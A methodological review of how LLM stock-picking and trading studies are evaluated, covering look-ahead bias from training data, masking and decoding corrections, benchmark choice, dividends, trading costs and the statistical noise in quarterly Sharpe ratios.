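The simplest way to stop a model from relying on its memory of past market results is to test it on dates after its training cutoff. This removes the problem completely if the stated cutoff is right.

Using only data from after a model's training cutoff makes the test short. Each new model has a later cutoff, so it starts with almost no usable history, and a fair comparison of several models can begin only after the latest of their cutoffs. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divided part of its testing into ten windows of about two months each between 2024 and 2026. Only the last window fell entirely after the cutoff of the paper's main model. A few months of results from a single market provide little evidence of how a model would do in different market conditions.

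A backtest that starts after the model's training cutoff can still let in knowledge of the future, through headlines published after the simulated trade or a stock list limited to companies that survived. A forward test prevents both problems, as well as leakage from the training data, provided that the researchers fix the picks and the rules in advance.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking makes older periods usable for testing by hiding company names and dates from the model. Zhu and colleagues built the KTD-Fin benchmark around it. In KTD-Fin, LLM agents trade the 300 large Chinese companies of the CSI 300 index using prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The benchmark replaces each ticker with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. When an agent looks up data, the software translates the aliases back, then masks the result before returning it.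 It also shuffles the aliases between runs.

The masks changed the reasons the main model gave for its trades. With real names visible, it described Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and cited a price jump by the chipmaker SMIC on a particular day in October, though neither fact was in the data. With names and dates hidden, it cited only returns, volatility and rankings. When the model received stock identifiers but no market data, it traded if the names were real and held cash if they were masked.

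A model might still recognise a company from the shape of its price history. To check, Zhu and colleagues gave the masked data to ten models and asked them to identify the stock and the date in 200 cases. The highest success rate for naming the stock was 3.0% with one guess and 10.2% with five. Five random guesses among 300 stocks would succeed about 1.7% of the time, so the best model did find some clues. But no model got both the stock (in five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time, and the clues were too few to explain much of a portfolio's return.

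This check covers only numbers from one Chinese index. News is harder to mask, because a product, a chief executive or an unusual event can identify the company. The masked version of Wang's benchmark also hides well-known people and products and rescales every share price to start at 100, but Wang warns that some clues remain.

Masking also removes knowledge that a real investor would have, such as what a company sells and who its competitors are. It would make the sector study's task impossible, because the models had to name stocks from memory.

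### Models trained only on older text

Another way to use older periods is to train a model only on text written up to a given date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them, so a page in the 2015 set may be much older than 2015 but can't be newer.

Teaching the models to follow instructions could have exposed them to knowledge of later events, because modern models write most of the examples usually used for this training. Yan and colleagues had a modern model turn each year's web pages into questions and answers. A script then rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the page nor on a short list of connecting words.

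Researchers can use the series to measure look-ahead bias directly. The models rated about 61,000 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a stock. When a model trained only on earlier years rated each headline, a portfolio that bought the "good" stocks and sold the "bad" ones short had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the latest model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the ratio rose to 3.65.

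Yan and colleagues also report a look-ahead premium of 26.4 basis points, which is the rise in next-day return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the contaminated and clean ratings. The predictive effect of the ratings as a whole grew by much less, from 28.3 basis points per standard deviation for the clean ratings to 33.0 for the contaminated ones, so most of the predictive power was there without memory.

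The weakness of this approach is that the models are tiny by current standards. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the 2024 version scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. Such a model can rate a headline, but it is a poor substitute for a large commercial model asked to choose and weight 20 stocks. Training a model as large as the commercial ones for every test date would cost far too much.

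### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

Two teams have tried to keep the large model but remove its memory while it answers. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Both methods change these scores without changing the model itself.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call their method FinCAD. It runs the model on two prompts. One contains the market data for the decision. The other leaves the data out and encourages the model to draw on what it knows about that stock and date. FinCAD then subtracts part of the second set of scores from the first:

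$$z = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{data}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose "buy" and "sell" are the only possible words. With the data, they score 2 and 1, which gives "buy" a probability of 73%. From memory alone, they score 3 and 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, "buy" ends up with 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and "sell" with 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so each word has a probability of 50%.

The strength $\alpha$ varies by stock and date. It increases when the model's confidence for a date is higher than its usual confidence for that stock. Equal confidence on all dates probably reflects a general opinion of the company, which FinCAD is meant to leave in place. After the cutoff, $\alpha$ should fall to about zero.

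Li and colleagues tested five models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020. The FinCAD correction reduced the most affected model's returns by an average of 67.1%. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B traded Nvidia, $100,000 grew to $1,089,000 without the correction and $237,000 with it.

A lower return could also mean that the method makes the model a worse trader. In 2025, after the cutoffs, FinCAD left Phi-4's trades in the five stocks unchanged and slightly improved Qwen2.5-14B's average return, which counts against this explanation. On general tests, four of the five models lost at most 1.7 points on average, though DeepSeek-7B lost 21 points on school mathematics. But even without the correction, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B beat simply holding the stock in only two of ten cases, so memory of the future is unlikely to account for all of the return that the correction removed.

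Li and colleagues also tested whether performance in the remembered years predicts later performance. They ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. The average rank correlation between the two periods was 0.779 without correction, 0.846 with FinCAD, 0.547 with names replaced by placeholders, and 0.482 with a stronger instruction not to use later knowledge. The last result is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, but eleven models and one later year are a small sample. FinCAD's improvement also disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

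The other method came out in December 2025. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train one small model on the information to remove and another on the information to keep. They then shift the large model's scores by the difference between the two:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{keep}} - z_{\text{remove}})$$

The correction lowers the probability of words that would be likely only for someone with the unwanted knowledge. It was tested on 41 company takeovers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorised, such as Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. Each prompt set the date to the end of the year before the takeover and asked which companies the buyer might consider. With the correction, the model named the real target significantly less often. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 77.9 to 77.6, while a variant that blocks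 the most suspicious words lowered it to 75.1.

Removing a model's knowledge of 41 known takeovers is much easier than removing its knowledge of everything that happened in the stock market in a given year, because a researcher has to know what to remove and collect text about it. The small models must also format their answers like the large one, or the subtraction compares unrelated words. Both methods need the scores for all possible next words, so they can't be used with most commercial models. Li and colleagues tested theirs only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

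### What the sector study discloses about its dates

With masking and score corrections largely unavailable, the sector study relied on training cutoffs. Voronina and colleagues give these dates for their models:

| Model | Training data up to | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | May 2024 | April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | Not stated |
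| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | November 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Early 2025 | May 2025 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini | Not stated | February 2025 |

Seven of the twelve models have stated training cutoffs before January 2025, when the first test window opened. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff falls in that month, and the training data of the two Claude 4 models extends into the window by an unstated amount. The training data of the two Grok models may or may not extend into the window.

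Voronina and colleagues acknowledge the overlap for the Claude 4 models but don't report results without those models. The overlap affects only the calm quarter, or at least affects it far more than the volatile one, so memory could produce the drop they found between the quarters. Memory is unlikely to be the main cause, because no model consistently beat the others and results within a sector were similar across models, including those whose training data ended well before 2025.

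The release dates rule out a forward test. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than five weeks after the second window closed, so it made its picks for both quarters after they had ended. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the Claude 4 models were released after the first window ended. The test therefore relies on the models' stated cutoffs to prevent hindsight, but those may not cover all the training text. Developers continue to adjust a model after the main training run and can use newer text to do so. GPT-5 was released ten months after its cutoff.

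Voronina and colleagues don't say when they ran the prompts or which version of Wikipedia's S&P 500 list they used. The only access dates in their references are 16 and 20 July 2025, both after the test had ended, for xAI's model documentation and a news report on the April sell-off. The list may well date from the same time, but nothing in the paper confirms this. Comparing the number of companies in each sector with the index provider's announcements of members joining and leaving might help date the list.

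The list's missing date matters because the researchers used the list to filter the models' picks. If it dates from July 2025, the filter removed companies that had left the index during the test, some of them after large losses. The sector index held those companies until they left, but a model's portfolio never held them, even if the model had picked them. Requiring a full price history could have had the same effect.

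Over six months, only a few companies enter or leave the index, so the advantage was probably small. In Wang's data, a list drawn up close to the test period gave no advantage. Survivorship is a bigger problem for the five years of past prices, because the optimiser used them to estimate expected returns and every company had survived to be on the list. This makes the estimates too optimistic, especially for companies that had recently joined the index after a long rise.

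Memory would be easier to check. One could leave out the three models whose training data is known to overlap the test period and the two without stated training cutoffs, then count the wins again. One could also ask each model how the stocks in a sector moved between January and March 2025, as Wang did for 2022, and see whether its answers are better than chance.

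## What the portfolio has to beat

A portfolio built without any knowledge of the future still has no score until a researcher compares it with something, and the choice of benchmark decides what the score measures. Voronina and colleagues used the cap-weighted sector index. They could also have used an equal-weighted sector index, random stocks from the same sector, or a portfolio with the same exposure to the market and to style factors. Each leaves different ways to win without picking good stocks:

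| Benchmark | What can produce a win besides good picks |
|---|---|
| Cap-weighted sector index | Holding less of the largest companies while they lag; risky or fashionable stocks; luck |
| Equal-weighted sector index | Risky or fashionable stocks; luck |
| Many random portfolios from the same sector | Risky or fashionable stocks; luck, but with known odds |
| Portfolio with the same exposures | Exposures missing from the calculation; luck |

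### The giants in a cap-weighted index

A few companies can outweigh all the others in a cap-weighted index. On 25 April 2025, Apple made up 6.3% of the S&P 500, Microsoft 5.9%, Nvidia 5.4%, and Amazon and Alphabet 4.0% each, according to Duality Research's *S&P 500 Sector Dashboard* (2025). Four weeks earlier, the whole Information Technology sector was 29.8% of the index, according to First Trust's *Top-Performing S&P 500 Index Subsectors YTD (thru 3/31)* (2025). Dividing the company weights by the sector weight gives Apple about 21% of the sector index, Microsoft 20% and Nvidia 18%, or roughly 59% together.

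In the same source, Health Care was the third-largest sector, at 11.1%. Consumer Discretionary and Communication Services were both smaller, so Amazon and Alphabet each made up more than a third of their sector's index.

The effective number of stocks, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is one measure of concentration. It equals 20 for 20 equal holdings and falls as the weights become less equal. The Information Technology index had 69 members, but with the weights above, its effective number was below nine.

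The sector study's portfolios could hardly match the benchmark's 59% holding in Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The optimised portfolios could hold at most 30% in the three companies, because each stock was capped at 10%, and the equally weighted portfolios held 15%. The model-weighted portfolios had no cap, but the models' stated aim of spreading money across sub-sectors suggests that these portfolios also held far less than 59%. Almost any such portfolio is in effect a bet that the three companies will do worse than the rest of the sector, even if that wasn't the intention.

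In the first quarter of 2025, that bet paid off in the market as a whole. The S&P 500 lost 4.3% including dividends, and First Trust's *S&P 500 Index in Q1* (2025) traces the entire loss to seven companies: Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla, Alphabet and Meta. Tesla fell 35.8% and Nvidia 19.3%. Because the losses were concentrated, 62% of the index's members beat the index, so a stock picked at random would probably have beaten it too. Only 27% of members beat the index in 2023, and 28% in 2024.

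Consumer Discretionary is the clearest case among the sectors. It made up roughly 11% of the S&P 500 and fell 13.8%, which took about 1.5 percentage points off the index. Amazon and Tesla accounted for 1.3 of those points, according to First Trust.

### Equal weights against cap weights in 2025

Duality Research's dashboards give returns since the start of the year and since the start of the month, for both versions of the S&P 500. Combining the April dashboard with Duality Research's edition of 23 May gives these approximate returns:

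| Period | Cap-weighted S&P 500 | Equal-weighted S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | −4.3% | −0.6% |
| 1 April to 23 May 2025 | +3.6% | +0.1% |

Equal weighting was almost four points ahead of cap weighting in the first quarter and about as far behind by late May. First Trust's *S&P 500 Index 1H* (2025) reports that the cap-weighted index gained 6.2% over the half-year, which implies a gain of about 11% in the second quarter.

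The sector portfolios did not, in general, have a four-point advantage in the calm quarter, because a sector benchmark removes it. In *A Tale of Two Markets*, Ganti (2025) split the four-point gap by sector and found that it came mainly from the equal-weighted index holding less Information Technology.

State Street's Select Sector funds and the S&P 500 sector indexes provide a natural experiment for single sectors, because they hold the same companies but the funds' rules limit the largest holdings. The table compares the funds' first-quarter returns, from YCharts' *Monthly Market Wrap* (2025), with those of the full indexes. The index returns come from the two First Trust notes on that quarter and a third, *The Only Constant Is Change* (2025).

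| Sector | Cap-weighted index | Fund with limits on the largest holdings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication Services | −6.2% | −0.1% | +6.1 points |
| Consumer Discretionary | −13.8% | −11.8% | +2.0 points |
| Information Technology | −12.7% | −11.0% | +1.7 points |
| Health Care | +6.5% | +6.5% | 0.0 points |
| Consumer Staples | +5.2% | +4.4% | −0.8 points |

The Communication Services fund beat its sector index by six points without any stock picking, because it limited its holdings of the largest companies. The same limits made no difference in Health Care and slightly hurt returns in Consumer Staples. A model that spread its money more evenly than the index could therefore have looked excellent in one sector and mediocre in another, even if its picks were equally good in both.

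### Dividends on one side only

The sector study may also have made its benchmark too easy to beat by counting dividends only for the portfolios. It used adjusted closing prices from Yahoo Finance for both the stocks and the indexes. For a stock, the adjustment adds back dividends, but an ordinary index level has none to add back, and the tickers listed in the study appear to be those of ordinary indexes.

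Leaving dividends out of a benchmark makes it easier to beat. Voronoi (2025) lists first-quarter sector returns that appear to exclude dividends, while First Trust's include them. Energy gained 9.3% in Voronoi's figures and 10.2% in First Trust's. The gap was about 0.6 percentage points for Consumer Staples, 0.4 for Health Care and less than 0.2 for Information Technology. If dividends were counted for the portfolio but not the benchmark, a portfolio identical to the Energy index would have appeared to beat it by 0.9 points in three months. Using the total-return versions of the indexes would avoid this error.

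### Separating the picks from the weights

Adding an equal-weighted sector index to the sector study would make it possible to split a model's excess return into three parts. Write $R_m$ for the model-weighted portfolio, $R_e$ for the same 20 stocks held equally, $R_E$ for the equal-weighted sector index and $R_C$ for the cap-weighted one. Then

$$R_m - R_C = (R_m - R_e) + (R_e - R_E) + (R_E - R_C)$$

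The three terms on the right are the effects of the model's weights, its picks, and equal weighting, which does not depend on the model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cap-weighted index loses 6%, the equal-weighted index returns zero, the model's stocks held equally gain 0.5%, and the same stocks at the model's own weights lose 1%. The model has beaten its official benchmark, the cap-weighted index, by five points. Its picks added half a point, its weights subtracted 1.5, and the other six came from not owning the index's largest companies. Voronina and colleagues already had all of these returns except $R_E$ for every model and sector.

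Equal weighting also favours some kinds of stocks over others. S&P Dow Jones Indices describes the equal-weighted S&P 500 as leaning towards smaller companies, cheap stocks and dividend payers, and away from recent winners. InvestmentNews' *Equally Weighting within Sectors* reports that the equal-weighted Information Technology index typically did better when the sector was becoming less concentrated. A portfolio could lose to an equal-weighted benchmark just because large companies had a good quarter.

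The right index depends on the question. An investor choosing between a model's portfolio and a cheap sector fund cares about the cap-weighted return, and not much about where any extra return came from. The equal-weighted index is much better for testing whether a model can tell good companies from bad ones, at least when the portfolio's weights are close to equal.

### Random stocks from the same sector

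Even the equal-weighted index gives only one number to beat, and it doesn't show how far from that number a portfolio could land by chance. Comparing the model's portfolio with many random portfolios drawn from the same sector does show this. If the model's portfolio beats 95% of them, a randomly chosen portfolio would do as well only about one time in twenty.

The spread of the random portfolios can be worked out without drawing any. Let the sector have $N$ stocks with return dispersion $s$, and draw $n$ of them at random to hold in equal amounts. The return of a single draw has variance $s^2$. Two different draws have a slightly negative covariance $c$, because taking a good stock leaves fewer good ones for the other draw. Drawing all $N$ stocks always gives the sector average, so the variance must then be zero:

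$$N s^2 + N(N-1)c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{s^2}{N-1}$$

For a portfolio of $n$ stocks, the variance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1)c\right] = \frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

and the standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

The factor $N-n$ is the number of stocks left out. When it is small, fewer portfolios are possible. There are only 1,771 ways to pick 20 of the 23 Energy companies, but about two billion billion ways to pick 20 of the 78 in Industrials.

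An Energy portfolio holds 20 of the sector's 23 companies, so it can beat the sector average only by leaving out the right three. Avoiding three companies that each trail the average by 12 points would take impressive foresight, yet the other 20 would then beat the average by only 36/20, or 1.8 points.

The formula assumes equal weights. With weights $w_i$ assigned to random stocks, the same argument gives

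$$s\sqrt{\frac{N\sum_i w_i^2 - 1}{N-1}}$$

The table uses $s$ = 12% for every sector, purely for comparison. The last column uses the weights of the maximum return portfolio, which are the most uneven weights the study's bounds allow.

| Sector | Members | Left out | Spread with equal weights | Spread with the most uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, Communication Services | 23 | 3 | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |
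| Utilities | 31 | 11 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Consumer Staples | 38 | 18 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Consumer Discretionary | 52 | 32 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Information Technology | 69 | 49 | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Industrials | 78 | 58 | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |

Uneven weights double the spread in the small sectors but increase it by less than a third in Industrials. Spreads also grow in proportion to $s$, so every number in the last two columns would double in a quarter with twice the return dispersion. At this level of dispersion, an excess return of two points would be unusual for a random equal-weighted portfolio in Energy but not in Industrials.

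These spreads are centred on the equal-weighted sector return, so the share of random portfolios that beat the index depends heavily on how the index is weighted. If equal weighting beat cap weighting by two points in a quarter and the portfolios' returns were normally distributed, about 81% of random Information Technology portfolios (with a spread of 2.3 points) and about 98% of random Communication Services portfolios (with a spread of 1.0 point) would beat the cap-weighted index. Limits on the largest holdings produced a six-point lead in Communication Services in early 2025. If equal weighting had a similar lead, almost every selection of 20 would have beaten the cap-weighted index.

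Leaving dividends out of the benchmark has the same effect. In Energy, it gives a portfolio a head start of 0.9 points, which is close to one standard deviation. If the two kinds of index had otherwise returned the same, that head start would have raised a random portfolio's chance of beating the benchmark from 50% to about 82%.

Wang applies this benchmark to trading agents, whose holdings change over time. Wang keeps an agent's daily weights, swaps each holding for a random stock from the same sector, and repeats this 200 times. The agent's score is its percentile among these random versions, so an agent with no skill would score 50 on average. Because the weights stay the same, an agent that holds half its money in cash is compared only with portfolios that do the same. Wang's list has only 56 stocks in eleven sectors, or about five per sector, so each swap has few alternatives and the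 test may miss a modest talent for choosing within a sector.

### The same market and style exposure

A model can also beat random portfolios just by favouring a type of stock that happens to be doing well. Researchers can correct for this by estimating what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to such types of stock alone.

Wang does this with a regression of the portfolio's daily returns:

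$$R_p - r_f = \alpha + \beta_M (R_M - r_f) + \beta_S F_S + \beta_G F_G + \beta_W F_W + e$$

$R_M$ is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The size factor $F_S$ is the return of small companies minus that of the fund, and the growth factor $F_G$ is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of the fund. The momentum factor $F_W$ compares the top third of the stock list with the bottom third, ranked by returns from six months to one month earlier. The regression estimates alpha and the four betas, and $e$ is the part of each day's return left unexplained.

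A sector portfolio should be compared with its sector index, either instead of the S&P 500 fund or alongside it. Otherwise a portfolio of oil companies would get a large alpha whenever oil companies as a group did well.

Here is an invented quarter in which the sector index returns 6%, a model's portfolio returns 8% and the risk-free rate is 1%:

| Factor | Portfolio's exposure | Factor's return | Contribution |
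|---|---|---|---|
| Sector index above the risk-free rate | 1.1 | +5.0% | +5.5 points |
| Size | 0.3 | −1.0% | −0.3 points |
| Momentum | 0.6 | +4.0% | +2.4 points |
| **All exposures** | | | **+7.6 points** |

The portfolio beat the index by two points. It earned 7.0 points above the risk-free rate, but a mix of funds with the same exposures would have earned 7.6, so its alpha is 7.0 − 7.6 = −0.6 points.

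Zhu and colleagues use a different method. For each day $t$, they run a regression across all the stocks in the market:

$$r_{i,t} = f_{0,t} + \sum_k x_{i,k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,k,t-1}$ is how strongly stock $i$ showed style $k$ before day $t$, for example how much its price had recently risen. The regression estimates the day's common return $f_{0,t}$ and the return $\lambda_{k,t}$ to each style. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, is specific to the stock. Multiplying each stock's terms by its portfolio weight and adding across stocks splits the portfolio's return into a market part, a style part and selection alpha.

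This method suits an agent that trades often, because it calculates exposures directly from what the agent held each day. Wang's regression estimates one average exposure for the whole period, which can be badly off for an agent that moves in and out of the market. Return and alpha can differ widely in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return of ten models and beat its index by 48 points, but its selection alpha was slightly below zero.

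Neither method measures skill conclusively. Alpha depends on which factors are included, and Wang uses four while Zhu and colleagues use nine styles. The effect of a missing factor is counted in alpha, where it looks like skill. Choosing the right style at the right time is also a skill, but the sector study provides only two quarters in which to observe it, and an investor who wants momentum stocks can buy a fund that holds them.

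Alpha is also hard to estimate precisely. In Wang's runs, with about a year of daily returns, its standard error was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. Over a single quarter, the same noise would give a standard error of about 3.6 points for that quarter's alpha. Comparing a portfolio with its own sector index should reduce the noise somewhat, but an alpha of −0.6 points, as in the example, would still be far too small to detect.

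### Trading costs

An index pays nothing to trade, but an investor does. A broker may charge a commission on each order. There is also the spread between the buying and selling price: if a share costs $100.02 to buy and fetches $99.98 when sold, buying it and selling it straight away loses four basis points. Large orders move the price as well. Wang's simulator charges five basis points per trade plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, then adds an amount for this market impact:

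$$\text{impact} = \text{daily volatility} \times \sqrt{\text{order size} / \text{average daily volume}}$$

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order equal to 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 20 basis points, while an order a hundred times smaller costs an extra 2 basis points.

The total of these charges depends on turnover, the amount traded relative to the portfolio's value. The sector study's portfolios kept the same stocks for six months, so buying them at five basis points would have cost 0.05% of the money invested, too little to explain any interesting result.

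Trading costs can determine whether a trading agent beats its benchmark. Zhu and colleagues charge five basis points to buy and 15 to sell, and their models' annual turnover ranged from 14 to 101 times the portfolio's value. At 101 times, trading costs are about 10% of the portfolio's value a year if turnover counts purchases and sales together, and about 20% if it counts only one side.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several LLM agents take roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio on five stocks over one year was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The paper adds that the published results are not detailed enough to recalculate the portfolio's Sharpe ratio or reconcile all the costs, so the halving is one example rather than a general rate.

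Many studies of LLM trading don't report costs fully enough to show whether a portfolio beats its benchmark after costs. Xu and colleagues examined 14 such studies and found that seven reported costs in part and seven didn't report them at all. They chose the studies by hand, so the counts can't be taken to represent the whole field. Leaving out costs raises the scores, and it can also change the ranking of two strategies if one trades much more than the other.

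### How often professionals win

Twice a year, S&P Dow Jones Indices reports in its SPIVA scorecards how often actively managed funds beat its own indexes. The company earns money from index funds, so it has an interest in the result, but others have long found the same general pattern. The table combines figures from S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025) and the latest edition, *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026).

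| Period | Active large-cap US funds that trailed the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 65% |
| First half of 2025 | 54% |
| 2025 | 79% |
| First half of 2026 | 67% |

The sector study covers the first half of 2025, which was an unusually good period for stock-pickers. Close to half of the professionals were ahead of the index at the end of June, but only about a fifth were by December. Being ahead after two quarters was therefore a poor predictor of results even for the rest of the same year.

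Fees only partly explain why active managers trail their benchmarks. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67% of large-cap accounts run for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, even before fees were deducted.

Professional managers can also beat their benchmark by holding stocks outside it. In the first half of 2026, S&P's index of mid-sized companies beat the S&P 500 by seven percentage points, and its small-company index did so by 14. Ganti and colleagues point out that a large-cap manager could have gained simply by owning some smaller companies, but two-thirds of large-cap managers still trailed the S&P 500.

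Fewer active funds beat index funds over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports Morningstar's ten-year figures for US large-cap funds. The share that survived and beat comparable index funds was 25.5% among funds that buy cheap stocks, 5% among those that buy fast-growing companies, and 10.5% among those that mix the two styles.

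A model in a sector test faces somewhat different odds from these funds. Most of the funds can choose among sectors, and they pay for research, trading and staff out of their returns, while the sector study's portfolios had no such costs. A model whose hypothetical portfolio beats a sector index has therefore met an easier standard than a fund that beats the S&P 500 after costs.

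## How scores are computed and how much of a difference is chance

A portfolio can beat its benchmark on one score and lose on another, and it can win on both by luck. Voronina and colleagues used two scores, one based on cumulative returns and one on the Sharpe ratio. For the cumulative-return score, they averaged each portfolio's daily value from the start of the quarter and compared it with the same average for the sector index.

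### The average of a path and its end

The average can favour a portfolio that ends the quarter behind. Here are two invented four-day paths, both starting at 100:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 106 | 105 | 104 | 102 | 104.25 |
| Index | 100 | 101 | 103 | 106 | 102.50 |

The portfolio returned 2% overall and the index returned 6%, even though the portfolio's average return was 1.75 points higher.

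The rule gives early returns more weight because they raise or lower every later value. Ignoring compounding, the average over $T$ days with returns $r_t$ is

$$1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{T-t+1}{T}\, r_t$$

In a 60-day quarter, the first day's return counts in full, the 31st day's counts half, and the last day's counts one-sixtieth. The score can sensibly be read as the expected result for someone who sells on a randomly chosen day of the quarter, though few readers would guess that from the word "outperform".

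The difference was large for some sectors in the first quarter of 2025. The table compares the study's scores for five sector indexes with the full-quarter returns that First Trust reported.

| Sector index | Average level relative to the start | Return over the whole quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Health Care | +5.5% | +6.5% |
| Consumer Staples | +3.2% | +5.2% |
| Communication Services | +1.6% | −6.2% |
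| Consumer Discretionary | −2.7% | −13.8% |
| Information Technology | −3.8% | −12.7% |

The Communication Services index lost 6.2%, but its score is positive because most of the loss came late in the quarter. Avoiding those late losses would have raised a portfolio's score only a little.

In the second quarter, the rule had the opposite effect. The market fell sharply in the first days of April, after President Trump announced new tariffs, and recovered over the following weeks. The average counts the early fall almost in full, but gives each day's recovery less weight the later it comes. A portfolio that fell two points further than its index in the first week and then caught up steadily by the end of June would finish level with the index but trail it by about one point on the average.

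The Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the order of the daily returns, since reordering them changes neither their mean nor their standard deviation. This may be one reason it disagrees with the average level. In the first quarter, most Industrials portfolios had a lower average level than their index, but Voronina and colleagues report that the models' portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than the indexes in almost all sectors.

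### Five chances to beat the index

In the study's results tables, a cell is green if the model-weighted portfolio beat the index, yellow if it didn't but at least one of the other four portfolios did, and red if all five did worse than the index. The study treats a yellow cell as good stock selection with weaker weighting.

Suppose a model's picks are no better than chance, so that each portfolio has a 50% chance of beating the index. If the five results were independent, at least one portfolio would win with probability

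$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 97\%$$

But the results are correlated, because the portfolios share the same stocks. If their excess returns are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation, the probability that a model with no skill avoids a red cell falls to 83% for a correlation of 0.5 and 71% for 0.8, and is still 60% for 0.95. The probability is higher in a quarter when equal weighting beats cap weighting.

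The green cells don't have this problem because they depend on one portfolio chosen in advance. Counting only those cells would test the models more fairly. To test stock selection separately, the study could have decided in advance to count only the equal-weighted portfolio.

### When a calmer portfolio scores worse

A negative Sharpe ratio rises towards zero when volatility increases, as the example with two losing portfolios showed. The reason is visible in the derivative of $S = (\bar R - r_f)/\sigma$ with respect to volatility:

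$$\frac{dS}{d\sigma} = -\frac{\bar R - r_f}{\sigma^2}$$

This is positive whenever the average return is below the risk-free rate.

Seven of the study's 22 sector-index results have negative Sharpe ratios, four in the first quarter and three in the second. In the first quarter, the Consumer Discretionary index had a daily ratio of −0.146, and the models' portfolios were 55% to 71% as volatile. A portfolio with the same average return as the index and 65% of its volatility would score −0.146/0.65 ≈ −0.22, which is worse than the index only because the portfolio is less volatile.

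The opposite happened to Energy in the second quarter. The index scored −0.065, and the portfolios were 1.2 to 1.4 times as volatile. A portfolio with the same average return as the index and 1.3 times its volatility would score −0.050 and beat the index. Reporting average returns and volatilities separately would avoid both errors.

The choice of risk-free rate matters much less. Voronina and colleagues set it at 2% a year, or about 0.008% per trading day. Using 4% would lower the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% by only about 0.008.

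### What 60 days of returns can measure

A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is an estimate, and a different 60 days would have given a different number. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how large this error is. For $n$ independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error is approximately

$$SE(S) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + S^2/2}{n}}$$

Most of the Sharpe ratio's standard error comes from estimating the average return. An average of $n$ returns has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives $1/\sqrt{n}$. The $S^2/2$ term accounts for the error in estimating volatility and is tiny for daily data.

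A daily Sharpe ratio computed from 60 returns has a standard error of about 0.13. The sector indexes' daily Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.146 to 0.120 in the first quarter and from −0.065 to 0.134 in the second, so all 22 are within 1.2 standard errors of zero. The data can't show whether any sector's long-run Sharpe ratio differs from zero, let alone how the sectors rank.

Real stock returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution, and large falls are often more common than large rises. Slides from QWAFAFEW (2017), a discussion group for quantitative investors, give a correction by Mertens that replaces the numerator with

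$$1 + \frac{S^2}{2} - \gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4 - 3}{4} S^2$$

Here $\gamma_3$ is skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and $\gamma_4$ is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme daily returns are more common. With a daily ratio of 0.1, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the standard error rises from 0.129 to 0.137. For a single portfolio over one quarter, the shape of the distribution affects the standard error much less than the number of days does.

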